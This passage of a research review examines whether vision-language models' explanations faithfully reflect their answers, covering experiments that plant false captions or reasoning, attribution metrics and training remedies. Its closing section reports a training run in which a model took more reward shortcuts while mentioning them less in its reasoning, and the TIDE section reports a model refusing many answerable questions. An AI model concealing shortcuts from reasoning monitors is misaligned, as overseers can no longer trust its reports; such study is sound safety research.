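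LLaVA-Med gave the answer implied by the text in only 16.0% of cases when the text was labeled "your own earlier finding", compared with 73.5% when the same text appeared where its reasoning would go. Telling a model that it wrote something therefore influences it much less than inserting the text as its reasoning. This matters for systems that summarize earlier parts of a conversation with phrases like "you previously found".

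### Left and right

Results varied widely by type of edit, which the overall scores don't show. When the edited text took the place of the model's reasoning, LLaVA-Med gave the implied answer for 86.0% of edits that added or removed a finding, and MedGemma for 74.3%. For edits that swapped left and right, LLaVA-Med gave the implied answer in only 5 of 29 cases and MedGemma in 18 of 38. When the text was presented as evidence instead, these left-right figures fell to 1 of 29 and 10 of 38.

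A model may ignore a false "right" because it detects the finding on the left, which would be good visual grounding even though it counts against the model in the scoring. Or, as Bhowal and Mahanta suspect, the model may have little ability to connect words for sides with its answer. Either way, a correct side in these models' explanations is weak evidence that the stated side produced the answer. Since confusing left and right can lead to surgery on the wrong side, a radiologist should check the side in the answer itself against the image.

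### Wrong captions and wrong first steps

Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, compared misleading text outside the model's reasoning with misleading text inside it. They used everyday images and questions about counting, direction and distance. For a question about how many chairs an image showed, a false caption could state that there were five. In another version, the model had to continue a line of reasoning that began with the same false statement.

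Both changes substantially lowered the accuracy of five open models trained by reinforcement learning. A correct caption or a correct first step raised accuracy, while an uninformative caption such as "This is an image" had little effect, so the content of the text mattered rather than the extra words. Warning the models that the text might be wrong reduced both the harm from false text and the benefit from correct text, which suggests that the models weren't checking the text against the image.

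In a related test, the models had to draw a box around an object described in words. A false statement about which side of the image the object was on reduced the overlap between SpaceR's box and the correct one by 39% when it was in the caption and by 80% when it was in the reasoning. For Video-R1, the overlap fell by 52% with the statement in the caption and by 19% with it in the reasoning, so placing text in the reasoning does not always have the larger effect.

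Zhao and colleagues also checked whether the reasoning and the final answer agreed. They call this "faithfulness", but it measures only consistency. Many correct answers failed even this check after a planted false first step. The models that best kept their accuracy contradicted their own reasoning most often. Models can also contradict their reasoning without any planted text. In one example, a model reasoned that the picture showed one curtain and then chose the option "2".

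Stopping the models from reasoning changed their accuracy by less than 2.3 percentage points in 23 of 25 comparisons and raised it by more in the other two. But inserting false reasoning made them do much worse. The inserted text could therefore override answers the models could often reach without reasoning, as in Cox and colleagues' text-only experiments.

The closed models (o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro) were more accurate than the open models when given misleading text, and they contradicted their reasoning less often. They often flagged conflicts between a caption and the image but sometimes followed the caption anyway, as when one reinterpreted a cooler as a "bucket". Zhao and colleagues could not write directly into the closed models' reasoning and had to instruct them to continue from the false text, so the test was not the same as for the open models.

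### Objections to editing the reasoning

Edited reasoning is text the model didn't write, and it often contradicts the image. Balasubramanian and colleagues avoided editing reasoning partly for that reason. CoT-Mediate provides some evidence for this concern. Showing MedGemma its own reasoning as evidence, even without edits, lowered its accuracy from 80.8% to 71.8%. Comparing accuracy after edits with this lower baseline removes part of the problem, but a model may still treat contradictory text differently from its ordinary reasoning.

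Zaman and Srivastava reduced the problem by using reasoning that the model had generated itself. Let $x$ be a question, $x_h$ the same question with a hint, $c$ and $c_h$ the reasoning the model writes for each, and $p_h$ the probability it gives to the hinted answer. They separated the hint's direct effect from its indirect effect through the reasoning:

$$\text{direct}=\mathbb{E}\bigl[p_h(x_h,c)-p_h(x,c)\bigr],\qquad \text{indirect}=\mathbb{E}\bigl[p_h(x,c_h)-p_h(x,c)\bigr].$$

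The direct effect comes from adding the hint while keeping the old reasoning, and the indirect effect comes from leaving out the hint but supplying the reasoning it produced. For the professor's hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three smaller models on all three sets of text questions, even though the reasoning never mentioned the hint. Pairing a question with reasoning written for another version of it is still artificial, but less so than editing a sentence.

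Another difficulty is that a model may simply copy a conclusion from the supplied text. Rahimiakbar and colleagues tested this on 50 photographs with misleading cues. Qwen2.5-VL answered 30 questions correctly when given the reasoning it had written when the cues were absent, 38 when given only the answer from that earlier run, and one when given the reasoning without the parts that identified the answer. The stated answer was enough to explain the benefit, but the stripped reasoning was mostly generic, so more informative visual steps might have helped.

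The same problem probably affects CoT-Mediate. LLaVA-Med's reasoning averaged fewer than 11 words per yes-or-no question, and one example was only a statement that the heart appears enlarged. If the question is whether the heart is enlarged, changing that statement effectively changes the answer. Edits that add or remove a finding made up about 60% of LLaVA-Med's eligible cases when the text replaced its reasoning, and the model followed those edits most. The high overall score therefore shows that the answer usually agrees with the last statement in the text. It is weaker evidence that the model reasons in several steps from an observation to a diagnosis.

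Reasoning can also determine the answer and still be wrong about the image. CoT-Mediate gives a higher score to a model that follows text the image contradicts, so a model that always relied on the image over its written reasoning would score low on mediation but might be safer. When the edited text appeared as evidence, LLaVA-Med changed 86 of its 265 correct answers and MedGemma changed 172 of 374. The share of answers MedGemma changed rose by 12.4 percentage points when a grey image replaced the real one, so the real image had kept it from following some false statements.

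In *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) report that medical models often answer image questions less accurately when they reason first than when they answer directly. They suspect that the written steps compound an early misreading of the image. In *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning in 18 vision-language models tended to reinforce an early choice of answer. If that choice comes from a misread shadow, the explanation may be wrong even when each step follows from the one before it.

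The medical models in the editing experiment were also small, with 7 billion parameters in LLaVA-Med and 4 billion in the version of MedGemma tested. Companies generally don't let users of their closed models place text directly in the model's reasoning, so outside researchers can't easily repeat the stronger version of the test on the leading commercial systems.

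## Comparing explanations with measurements inside the model

Researchers can measure which parts of an image influenced a model's answer and compare them with the parts that influenced its explanation. They can also search the model's internal states for signs that it answered without using the image. Both methods require open models, whose weights anyone can download.

Researchers use attribution methods to compare image regions. Gradient methods calculate how fast an output's probability would change if an input feature changed slightly. Perturbation methods cover parts of the image and record how the probability changes. Attention methods use weights that the model computes for each word it writes. These weights set how much information the model takes from each earlier token, including image tokens.

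### Whether answer and explanation depend on the same regions

Wu and Mooney (2018), in *Faithful Multimodal Explanation for Visual Question Answering*, built a system that divides each image into objects. One network answers the question, and another writes an explanation from the objects the first network weighted most. Wu and Mooney then used Grad-CAM, a gradient method, to estimate how much each object contributed to the answer and to the explanation. Their faithfulness score is the cosine similarity of the two lists of contributions:

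$$S_f(y)=\cos\bigl(g(s,v),\,g(\log p(y),v)\bigr),\qquad \cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}.$$

Here $v$ stands for the objects' features, $s$ for the score of the chosen answer, $y$ for the explanation and $g$ for Grad-CAM. The result is 1 if the contributions are in the same proportions and 0 if they are unrelated. For example, if a surfer, a surfboard and a wave contribute 3, 2 and 0 to the answer "surfing" but 1, 0 and 3 to the explanation, the result is $3/(\sqrt{13}\sqrt{10})\approx 0.26$. It is low because the explanation depends mostly on the wave, which contributes nothing to the answer.

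The people who wrote the explanations in VQA-X couldn't know what the answering network would rely on. Wu and Mooney therefore dropped training explanations that scored below 0.3 or belonged to questions the network got wrong, which left about 15,000 of 29,000. After training on these, the system generated explanations that scored 0.45 on average, compared with 0.38 after training on 15,000 chosen at random. Adding the score to the training objective raised the average to 0.56.

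Wu and Mooney used Grad-CAM both to select the training data and to measure the result, so some improvement was to be expected. They also checked the result with LIME, a perturbation method that hides random sets of objects and fits a simple linear model to the changes in the answer. They measured how closely the objects named in the explanation resembled the two that LIME ranked as most influential. The average similarity was 0.60 with random training explanations, 0.65 with filtered ones and 0.71 with the added objective, so the improvement wasn't limited to Grad-CAM. But this check compares each influential object with the closest one the explanation names, so naming more objects can raise the score but never lower it.

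### Three metrics and an unexpected result

Ambsdorf (2022), in *Benchmarking Faithfulness*, extended the comparison to the words of the question and replaced Grad-CAM with integrated gradients. A feature can be decisive and still have a gradient near zero, because the model is already so certain that a small change makes no difference. Integrated gradients deal with this by adding up the gradients along a path from a blank input $x'$ to the real input $x$. For feature $i$ and model output $f$,

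$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

Ambsdorf's first metric, Attribution-Similarity, calculates the cosine between answer and explanation separately for the image and the question, rescales each from 0 to 1, and averages them. A score of 0.5 thus means that the two attributions are unrelated. The other two metrics adapt the tests of comprehensiveness and sufficiency to written explanations. If $r_k$ is the $k$ percent of features that mattered most to the explanation, and $m$ the probability of the original answer, then

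$$\text{NLE-Comprehensiveness}=\operatorname*{mean}_k\,[m(x)-m(x\setminus r_k)],$$
$$\text{NLE-Sufficiency}=\operatorname*{mean}_k\,[m(x)-m(r_k)].$$

A faithful explanation should have high NLE-Comprehensiveness and low NLE-Sufficiency, because the answer should depend on the features behind the explanation and need little else.

To test the metrics, Ambsdorf changed the inputs to the explanation generator in a model called e-UG. The generator normally receives the answering network's internal features and the text of the question and answer. Ambsdorf expected the explanations to be more faithful without the text, because the generator would have to rely on the internal features, and least faithful with only the text. The table shows Attribution-Similarity on VQA-X and on e-SNLI-VE, a much larger dataset in which the task is to decide whether an image supports a sentence, contradicts it or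 leaves it open.

| Input to the explanation generator | VQA-X, image | VQA-X, text | e-SNLI-VE, image | e-SNLI-VE, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features, question and answer | 0.521 | 0.637 | 0.497 | 0.524 |
| Features and answer | 0.414 | 0.547 | 0.516 | 0.571 |
| Features and question | 0.562 | 0.481 | 0.501 | 0.586 |
| Features only | 0.546 | 0.485 | 0.497 | 0.646 |
| Question and answer only | – | 0.599 | – | 0.450 |

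The text scores followed the expected order on e-SNLI-VE but not on VQA-X, where the generator without internal features scored higher than all three generators that Ambsdorf had expected to be more faithful than the original. The image scores were close to 0.5 in most cases, so by this measure the image regions behind the answers were almost unrelated to those behind the explanations. The other two metrics didn't show the expected pattern either, and neither correlated with Attribution-Similarity across individual examples.

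Such a failure could have several causes. The metric may be poor, or the attributions it compares may be mostly noise. Ambsdorf notes that many words in an explanation, such as articles and stock phrases, don't depend on the image but still count towards the score. The expectation may also have been wrong, since a generator that receives only internal features can still use different features from those that determined the answer. Chance may have played a part too, since accuracy on VQA-X varied by almost 3 percentage points between versions even though the answering network had the same design in all of them. Without an independent way of knowing which version was more faithful, the test can't distinguish between these causes.

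Even a high score does not show that an explanation is based on the image details it mentions. In one example, the model identified a sport as snowboarding, and the image attributions for the answer and explanation were almost identical, with a score of 0.97. The explanation mentioned snow, but according to integrated gradients, the snowy surroundings had no significant influence on the explanation. Ambsdorf suggests that the model had simply learned to associate snowboards with snow.

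### Checking the attribution methods

These metrics are partly circular because they check an explanation against an attribution method, which is itself an unverified explanation of the model. Ambsdorf explicitly assumes that attribution is reliable. But a noisy method can make a faithful explanation look unfaithful, and a method that highlights the same regions whatever the output will make almost any explanation look faithful. Checking one method against another, as Wu and Mooney did with LIME, helps only if the two don't share errors.

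Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, tried to get around this by finding cases in which they knew from experiments what an answer depended on. They took chest X-rays on which experts had drawn boxes around findings and asked six open models, "Is there evidence of [finding] in the image?" They kept a case only if it passed three tests:

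1. The model answered correctly.
2. The answer changed when an image editor replaced the finding with tissue that didn't show it.
3. The answer stayed the same when the editor changed the area outside the box.

The resulting benchmark, MedGround-Bench, has 1,880 cases with direct answers and 2,060 with step-by-step reasoning. Depending on the model and dataset, only 1.4% to 20.3% of the questions passed all three tests. Gemma 3 4B answered 84.7% of the questions from one dataset correctly when it answered directly, but only 3.0% passed. The correct answer was always "yes", so a model that tends to say "yes" would look accurate. But a question that didn't pass doesn't necessarily mean the model failed to use the finding, because the editor may have left traces of it, or the evidence may have extended beyond the box, as when an enlarged heart has to be judged against the width of the chest.

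Xiong and colleagues then tested whether 11 existing attribution methods and a new one called MedFocus could find the boxed region. The table covers direct answers only. For MedFocus and six of the existing methods, it gives the average overlap between the region the method found and the experts' boxes, as a percentage of the total area the two cover together.

| Method | ImaGenome | VinDr-CXR | PadChest-GR |
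|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to box its evidence | 8.2 | 2.5 | 7.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 11.7 | 9.4 | 13.1 |
| Attention weights from one part of the model | 15.9 | 6.9 | 14.3 |
| Covering one patch at a time | 22.2 | 13.6 | 20.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.5 | 8.5 | 20.3 |
| Attention weighted by gradients | 39.2 | 7.7 | 22.7 |
| MedFocus | 54.3 | 14.9 | 33.0 |

When the models were asked to draw boxes around the evidence for their own answers, their boxes overlapped very little with the experts' boxes, even though the evidence in the experts' boxes had been shown to affect those answers. A box that a model draws with its explanation is therefore poor evidence of what the model relied on. Gradient-weighted attention did better, but it covered at least 99.9% of the experts' boxes only because it marked far too much of the image. Comparing an answer with an explanation this way would probably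 show agreement in nearly every case.

Some of the low scores come from the way Xiong and colleagues converted heat maps into boxes. When they chose the cut-off separately for each method and model, the average overlap for integrated gradients doubled from 13.2% to 26.4%. MedFocus still did better, at 37.9%. The results show that the assumption behind Wu and Mooney's and Ambsdorf's earlier scores needs testing for each model, but not that those scores were wrong, since they came from different models.

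MedFocus blacks out one anatomical region at a time, such as the left lung or the heart, and measures how much less likely the model's original output becomes. For region $c$, with $\tilde{x}_c$ the image without it and $y_t$ the $t$-th word of the output,

$$\Delta_c=\sum_t \max\bigl(0,\ \log p(y_t\mid x,q,y_{<t})-\log p(y_t\mid \tilde{x}_c,q,y_{<t})\bigr).$$

The method reports whichever region, or one of a few preset pairs such as both lungs, gives the largest drop. On a subset of cases, the original answer's average probability was 0.22 with the chosen region blacked out, compared with 0.57 with an equally large area elsewhere blacked out. Because the drop is summed over individual words, the method can also show which parts of an explanation depend on which region. In one example, the early words of the reasoning depended on the lungs and the later, more specific ones on the heart. MedFocus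 has an advantage on ImaGenome, which supplied its list of anatomical regions. It can't isolate anything smaller than those regions, such as a nodule.

Causal validation gives researchers a reference for testing attribution methods, and a radiologist can inspect the edited X-rays it relies on. However, it shows only that the boxed region was necessary for the answer, and the model may have used other evidence as well. It also covers only correct answers. If a model mistakes a fold of skin for pneumonia, no expert has drawn a box around the fold, so nobody knows whether a method that works on MedGround-Bench would find it.

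### Attending to a difference but describing it wrongly

*SPD-Faith Bench* (Lv, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared attention with what models write about pairs of nearly identical photographs. In each of the 3,000 pairs, one or more objects have changed colour, moved or disappeared. General knowledge is of little help, so models must compare the images. GLM-4.5V detected a difference in 92.5% of pairs with several changes, but scored only 58.3% on whether its reasoning matched the visual evidence. Lv and colleagues call this score "reasoning faithfulness", but it measures explanation correctness.

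Some models also contradicted themselves, answering "yes" when Lv and colleagues asked whether two images were the same and again when asked separately whether they were different. GPT-4o's contradiction rate rose from 5.0% on easy pairs to 22.8% on hard ones, while the rate for the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 23.0% to 12.2%.

Attention maps suggested two kinds of failure. In one, the model paid almost no attention to the place where the images differed. In the other, it attended to the right place, but its explanation contradicted what was there. Lv and colleagues interpret the second as a rationalization that overrides the evidence the model attended to. But attention weights show where a model takes information from, not how it interprets that information. The model may have misread the object, in which case its explanation could accurately reflect the misreading. Attention weights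 were also a poor guide to the evidence on MedGround-Bench, which included two models from the Qwen2.5-VL family.

An intervention provides somewhat stronger evidence. Lv and colleagues increased Qwen2.5-VL-7B's attention to the image, weakened the layers that seemed to override it, and favoured words whose probability fell when key regions were hidden. The share of consistent answers rose from 38.2% to 43.8%, and the reasoning score from 29.5% to 33.7%. This suggests that weak use of the image contributed to the errors, but because the three changes were made together, it's unclear which mechanism was responsible.

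### Looking for mirage answers in internal states

Another approach is to train a probe on a model's internal activations, as Cox and colleagues did to predict answers to text questions. This could help detect mirage answers, because Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between image descriptions that models wrote with and without an image. *Mirage Probes* tests whether activations can reveal when a model was given an image but its answer didn't depend on it.

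The researchers ran two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B, with and without each image. They labelled a response "mirage-like" if the answer stayed the same without the image and the wording was very similar, and "non-mirage-like" if the model expressed uncertainty or declined to answer without the image. To keep the probes from just learning the topic of a question, they reworded each question four times and looked for cases where one wording produced a mirage-like response and another did not.

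On VQA-RAD, probes trained on these pairs were right 75% of the time for Ovis and 72% for Qwen, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier that saw only the words of the responses was right 62% and 59% of the time, so the activations contained information that the words did not. Without the matched pairs, the word classifier did better than the simple linear probe on VQA-RAD, which shows how easily a probe can seem to detect a mechanism when the wording alone could explain its accuracy.

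Accuracy rose to 97% and 96% when the probes received the difference between the activations with and without the image. These figures are less impressive than they look because the labels also come from comparing the model's text with and without the image. If removing the image barely changes the text, it may also barely change the activations. As with any test that removes the image, a mirage-like label doesn't prove that the model ignored the image when it had one.

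The researchers suggest that there are two kinds of mirage answer, one in which the model relies on the text and one in which it forms an internal representation of an image that isn't there. As evidence, they measure how much the question $Q$ raises the probability of the correct answer $a^*$ compared with an uninformative prompt $Q_\emptyset$:

$$\mathrm{PHI}=\log p(a^*\mid Q)-\log p(a^*\mid Q_\emptyset).$$

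For Ovis, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level questions, but −0.41 on VQA-RAD, where the text made the correct answer less likely. The researchers conclude that mirage answers on VQA-RAD mostly come from imagined images. But on the other two benchmarks, the probes did not become more accurate when questions that seemed to need an image were separated from those that didn't. One might expect an improvement if each group had its own mechanism. The researchers present the distinction as a hypothesis and describe their findings as correlational.

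Cox and colleagues also tested their probes by pushing the activations along the direction each probe found. A similar test for images would be to push the activations and then swap in another patient's X-ray. If the probe has found a direction that controls reliance on the image, the push should change how often the answer follows the new X-ray. *Mirage Probes* includes no such intervention and, as Ahmed and colleagues point out, no wrong images.

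## Training and system design meant to tie explanations to the image

Reinforcement learning usually rewards a model for correct answers but not for using the image. Zafar and colleagues tested whether this training weakens visual grounding by comparing Qwen2.5-VL-7B before and after it on 400 medical image questions from the test sets of four benchmarks. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 58.8%, or nine more correct answers. But when the researchers swapped each image for a random one from the same benchmark, the trained model changed only 39.8% of its answers, compared with 48.2% for the original model.

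Zafar and colleagues conclude that training made the model use images less, but their results on VQA-RAD complicate this. There the trained model also changed fewer answers than the original (29% against 43%), but its accuracy rose more when it had the right image instead of a random one (17 percentage points against 9). The questions were the same with either image, so their wording can't explain the larger gain. The original model may have changed many answers for no good reason. Over all four benchmarks, the gain from having the right image fell from 12.7 to 10.0 points, a drop that could easily be due to chance with 400 questions.

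Zhao and colleagues trained models and found that the reasoning and the final answer agreed less often as accuracy rose. Adding misleading captions to the training examples made the models more resistant to such captions but didn't stop the decline in agreement. Adding a reward for agreement restored it, but combining that reward with the misleading captions made training unstable and risked leaving the models reliant on shortcuts. A more basic limit is that a model can earn the reward by writing reasoning that fits its answer, even if that reasoning didn't produce the answer. *Of Chains and Gains* (2026) cites earlier work in which rewarding outcomes similarly raised accuracy without making the reasoning faithful.

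### Learning from doctors' explanations

Another approach is to train models on explanations that experts have linked to the image. For *S-Chain* (Le-Duc, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), three doctors spent a total of around 2,100 hours annotating about 12,000 brain MRI images for signs of dementia. For each image, they drew boxes around the relevant regions, described abnormalities such as a shrunken hippocampus, graded them on standard scales, and chose a diagnosis of no, mild or moderate dementia. A model trained on S-Chain learns to write these four steps in order.

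For comparison, Le-Duc and colleagues trained the same models on the diagnosis alone, or on boxes and explanations that GPT-4.1 had generated after seeing the correct answer. Training on the doctors' explanations gave the best results. It raised accuracy over diagnosis-only training from 49.4% to 60.4% for the medical model ExGra-Med, and by 2.9 to 13.5 percentage points for four other models. It beat training on GPT-4.1's explanations by 4 to 5 points. The 1,542 test images came from only nine patients, so these figures may not hold for other patients.

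ExGra-Med's boxes overlapped the doctors' boxes by 25.3% after training on S-Chain and by 4.3% after training on GPT-4.1's annotations. Its descriptions also became more similar to the doctors'. Some of this improvement was to be expected, because the test used the same kind of annotation the model had learned from. Even at 25.3%, most of the area covered by the two sets of boxes was not shared.

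Le-Duc and colleagues came closer to testing faithfulness by giving ExGra-Med parts of the correct explanation and letting it complete the rest. Providing the coordinates of the correct boxes raised accuracy by only about 2 points, to 62%, but adding the correct descriptions raised it to 99%. The diagnosis therefore depended heavily on the descriptions and hardly at all on the coordinates. Accuracy was 73% when the researchers drew the boxes on the image instead of writing out their coordinates, so the model made better use of boxes drawn on the image.

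Bhowal and Mahanta object that S-Chain improves models' written reasoning without testing whether their answers depend on it. The experiment with supplied descriptions partly answers this objection by showing that a description can determine the diagnosis. But a description such as "no atrophy" comes close to stating the diagnosis, and the doctors wrote it, not the model. A stronger test would apply Bhowal and Mahanta's edits to the model's own description. The evidence for S-Chain consists mostly of measurements of accuracy, overlap with boxes and similarity to the doctors' text.

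### The accuracy cost of reasoning first

Asking for reasoning can also make answers worse. In *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts*, Wu and colleagues asked seven models medical questions, once requesting only a word or phrase and once requesting step-by-step reasoning before the answer. Reasoning lowered accuracy in 34 of 35 comparisons across five benchmarks. The average loss ranged from 1.4 percentage points for Grok-4-fast to 14.3 for Hulu-Med, a medical model. They also tested one model, Qwen3-VL, on general benchmarks, where reasoning improved its accuracy.

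They attribute the loss to a "perception bottleneck". A model that reasons before answering has to describe the image in words, and its later steps rely increasingly on that description. Medical findings are often subtle, so the description may omit a faint shadow or misname it. A model that answers directly doesn't need a written description.

To test this explanation, Wu and colleagues gave four models a box around the relevant region and an expert-level model's description of the image. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on SLAKE, a set of radiology questions, with and without both aids.

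| Model | Direct answer | Reasoning first | Direct answer, with aids | Reasoning first, with aids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 71.91 | 66.16 | 84.35 | 84.45 |
| InternVL3-8B | 73.99 | 68.71 | 85.11 | 85.29 |
| Lingshu-7B | 82.00 | 75.77 | 85.57 | 85.77 |
| Hulu-Med-7B | 87.37 | 63.24 | 88.50 | 77.85 |

The aids helped much more when the models reasoned first. With the aids, three models scored higher when reasoning first than when answering directly, but by at most 0.2 points, so the aids are better described as removing the loss from reasoning than as making it the better method. Hulu-Med still did much worse with reasoning. Incorrect boxes and descriptions lowered accuracy, as expected from the bottleneck. However, a good description may contain the answer, in which case the model no longer needs to interpret the image.

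Answer format may also explain part of the loss. Prompts that ask for a word or phrase suit benchmarks with short reference answers, and the two specialized medical models, which lost the most, may have learned to give short answers.

When Wu and colleagues blurred the image or replaced it with a black one, accuracy also fell more for models that reasoned first than for models that answered directly. They suggest this was partly because direct answers relied more on the text of the question. If so, some of the advantage of answering directly came from lucky guesses, and reasoning first may depend more on the image even though it is less accurate. They measured only accuracy, so their experiments don't show whether the written reasoning was faithful.

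A hospital that requires an explanation for every answer has to decide whether the model should write it before or after answering. Reasoning first may lower accuracy, but an explanation written afterwards can't have contributed to the answer. Supplying boxes and descriptions could help with both problems if they already exist in a patient's records, though someone would have to check them.

### Rewarding useful visual evidence

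Some models can zoom in on parts of an image while they reason. Each enlarged crop becomes part of the model's input, and a reader can see which regions the model selected. In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether the crops affected the answers of two such models, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner. They replaced the crops with others from the wrong part of the image and left the written reasoning unchanged. In a separate test, they kept the crops and had GPT-4o insert mistakes into the written reasoning. The table shows by how many percentage points each change reduced accuracy on V\* Bench, which asks about small objects in detailed photographs. The last row shows results for a model that Liu and colleagues trained with a new reward.

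| Model | Wrong crops | Mistakes in the text |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 1.05 | 13.09 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 1.64 | 8.20 |
| Model trained with the new reward | 3.66 | 17.80 |

Replacing the crops with wrong ones had no statistically significant effect for DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner. Liu and colleagues blame the training reward, which encouraged the models to zoom in whether or not the crop showed anything useful. But their test probably understates the importance of the crops, because the models still had the full image and the unchanged text may already have described what the original crop showed.

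The new reward gives credit for crops that contain enough evidence to answer the question. For a response $y$, it is

$$r(y)=r_{\text{acc}}(y)+r_{\text{format}}(y)+\alpha\,r_s(y)\,r_m(y).$$

The first two terms reward a correct answer and the right format, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the new part. The term $r_s$ is 1 if a second model can answer correctly from the crops alone, and 0 otherwise. The term $r_m$ is the average amount of image data in the crops across several responses to the same question, divided by the amount in the response being scored. If the average is 400 image tokens and a response uses 200, $r_m$ is 2, so the response earns double credit if its crops are sufficient and none if they aren't. Without $r_m$, the model learned to select very large regions, sometimes the whole image, which satisfied $r_s$ without pointing to any particular evidence.

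After training with the new reward, the model produced crops that were enough for GPT-4o to answer the question in 75.9% of cases on V\* Bench, compared with 41.0% for crops from Pixel-Reasoner, the main baseline. The two models had different training data, but when Liu and colleagues trained the same starting model with each of three rewards, the new reward also produced more informative crops than the other two.

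This is one of the few remedies whose developers tested a form of faithfulness, namely whether the answer depends on the evidence shown. The improvement was modest. Wrong crops now had a significant effect on V\* Bench, but on two sets of very high-resolution images the average effect was still too small to distinguish from chance. Mistakes in the text reduced accuracy almost five times as much as wrong crops did. All the images were general ones, so it's unclear whether the method would work on X-rays.

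Researchers have designed other rewards for medical models. *A visual large language foundational model for medical image recognition* (2026) describes rewards for drawing boxes that overlap annotated lesions, covering the expected medical concepts and structuring the response well. *Breaking Failure Cascades* (2026) combines rewards for the answer, for each reasoning step and for a suitable number of steps. A model could earn all of these rewards without basing its answer on the boxes, concepts or reasoning steps it produces. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Immediate and Prospective Credit Assignment* (2026) comes closer to rewarding the use of evidence, because it credits each inspection of the image for supporting the answer or leading to a better next inspection. In its results, the paper emphasizes accuracy on medical benchmarks.

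### Checking each step as the model writes

A system can also check an explanation without retraining the model. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful-First Reasoning, Planning, and Acting for Multimodal LLMs*, use separate models to verify each reasoning step. One model lists the objects that the step mentions. Another estimates the probability $c_p$ that each object is in the image, and an object detector searches for it and reports a confidence $c_g$. The combined confidence is

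$$c=0.7\,c_p+0.3\,c_g.$$

An object scores 1 if $c$ is above 0.6, 0 if it is below 0.4, and $c$ itself in between. A step's score is the average of its objects' scores. For example, a step that mentions a bicycle with $c=0.71$ and a bus with $c=0.27$ scores 0.5. When a step's score is too low, the system gives the model the detector's evidence and has it rewrite the step.

Li and colleagues compared this method with ordinary step-by-step reasoning on four sets of everyday images. The average score rose from 48.2% to 58.9% for Qwen2.5-VL, from 46.6% to 56.9% for InternVL3 and from 45.7% to 51.7% for LLaVA-OneVision. An increase was likely because the same checks guided the rewriting and produced the scores. Accuracy on one benchmark rose from 70.1% to 74.5% for Qwen2.5-VL and stayed about the same for the other two models. Qwen2.5-VL's average time per response on that benchmark rose from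 4.7 to 14.0 seconds.

Li and colleagues' "perceptual faithfulness" is a limited form of explanation correctness, since their system mainly checks whether objects exist. On an X-ray, a similar check might confirm that there is a lung but not that the pale area in it is fluid. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure whether the reasoning matched the model's decision process. They expect better-grounded steps to make a match more likely, but if a hidden cue determined the answer, correcting the objects in the explanation would make it more convincing without bringing it closer to how the model decided.

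### Teaching a model to decline

The remedies so far assume that the model has the right image. Ahmed and colleagues developed a method called TIDE for cases in which it doesn't. Ordinary training leaves these cases out.

TIDE first trains the connection between the image and language parts of the model to match each question with its own image rather than with four wrong ones. It then presents every training question four times, once each with the correct image, a blank image, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image of a different kind. The target is the correct answer for the correct image, and a statement that the model can't answer from this image for the other three.

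This lowered the rate of mirage answers in all 15 training runs, which covered ten models. The rates were 45–88% before training and 3–18% after. The table shows average percentages from four runs with Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Measure | Original model | After TIDE |
|---|---|---|
| Mirage answers, blank image | 73.9 | 0.4 |
| Mirage answers, wrong image of a different kind | 23.7 | 3.5 |
| Mirage answers, wrong image of the same kind | 37.5 | 24.4 |
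| Refusals with the correct image | 2.6 | 14.8 |

The method almost eliminated mirage answers to blank images, but it worked much less well when the model received another patient's scan, the most realistic medical error. Mirage answers remained most common on chest X-rays, which look very similar to one another. The trained model also refused far more questions that it should have answered. In one run with InternVL3-8B, the mirage rate fell to 2.9%, but the model refused 44.3% of the questions paired with the correct image, and its accuracy dropped from 52.9% to 35.9%.

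Further comparisons show that the training depended on including blank and wrong images. When Ahmed and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-VL to refuse unanswerable questions using only correct images, it still gave mirage answers 77.3% of the time. With blank and wrong images in the training data, the rate was 6.1%. Wrong images chosen at random worked about as well as similar ones. The first training stage alone raised the mirage rate from 45.0% to 72.6%.

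Developers can also make a model decline to answer without retraining it. A separate program that rejects images unrelated to the question reduced Qwen2.5-VL's mirage rate to 6.0%, the same as in one of the TIDE runs, with slightly fewer wrong refusals. But the retrained model correctly answered 45.4% of the questions with valid images, compared with 38.4% for the original model with the program, which can only discard answers. Telling the original model to abstain when it lacked evidence gave a mirage rate of 7.0% but made it refuse 38.0% of the questions with valid images.

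These experiments measure whether a model declines to answer and how often its answers are right, but they don't test whether its explanations for those answers are faithful.

### Training that hides shortcuts

Training the explanation directly can make it less faithful. In its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), Google estimated the effect of such training from a small run that was not part of any production model. When the run trained the model's written reasoning directly, the model took more shortcuts that it didn't mention, earning the reward without doing the task as intended.

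Cheng (2026) quotes the figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the course of training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. Yet features of the solutions that are typical of shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those features are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, the number of unmentioned ones grew about fourfold:

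$$1.26\times\frac{36.4}{11.2}\approx 4.1.$$

Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have seen far fewer signs of shortcuts and might have concluded that the model had improved. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the training process, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's conclusion that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline.

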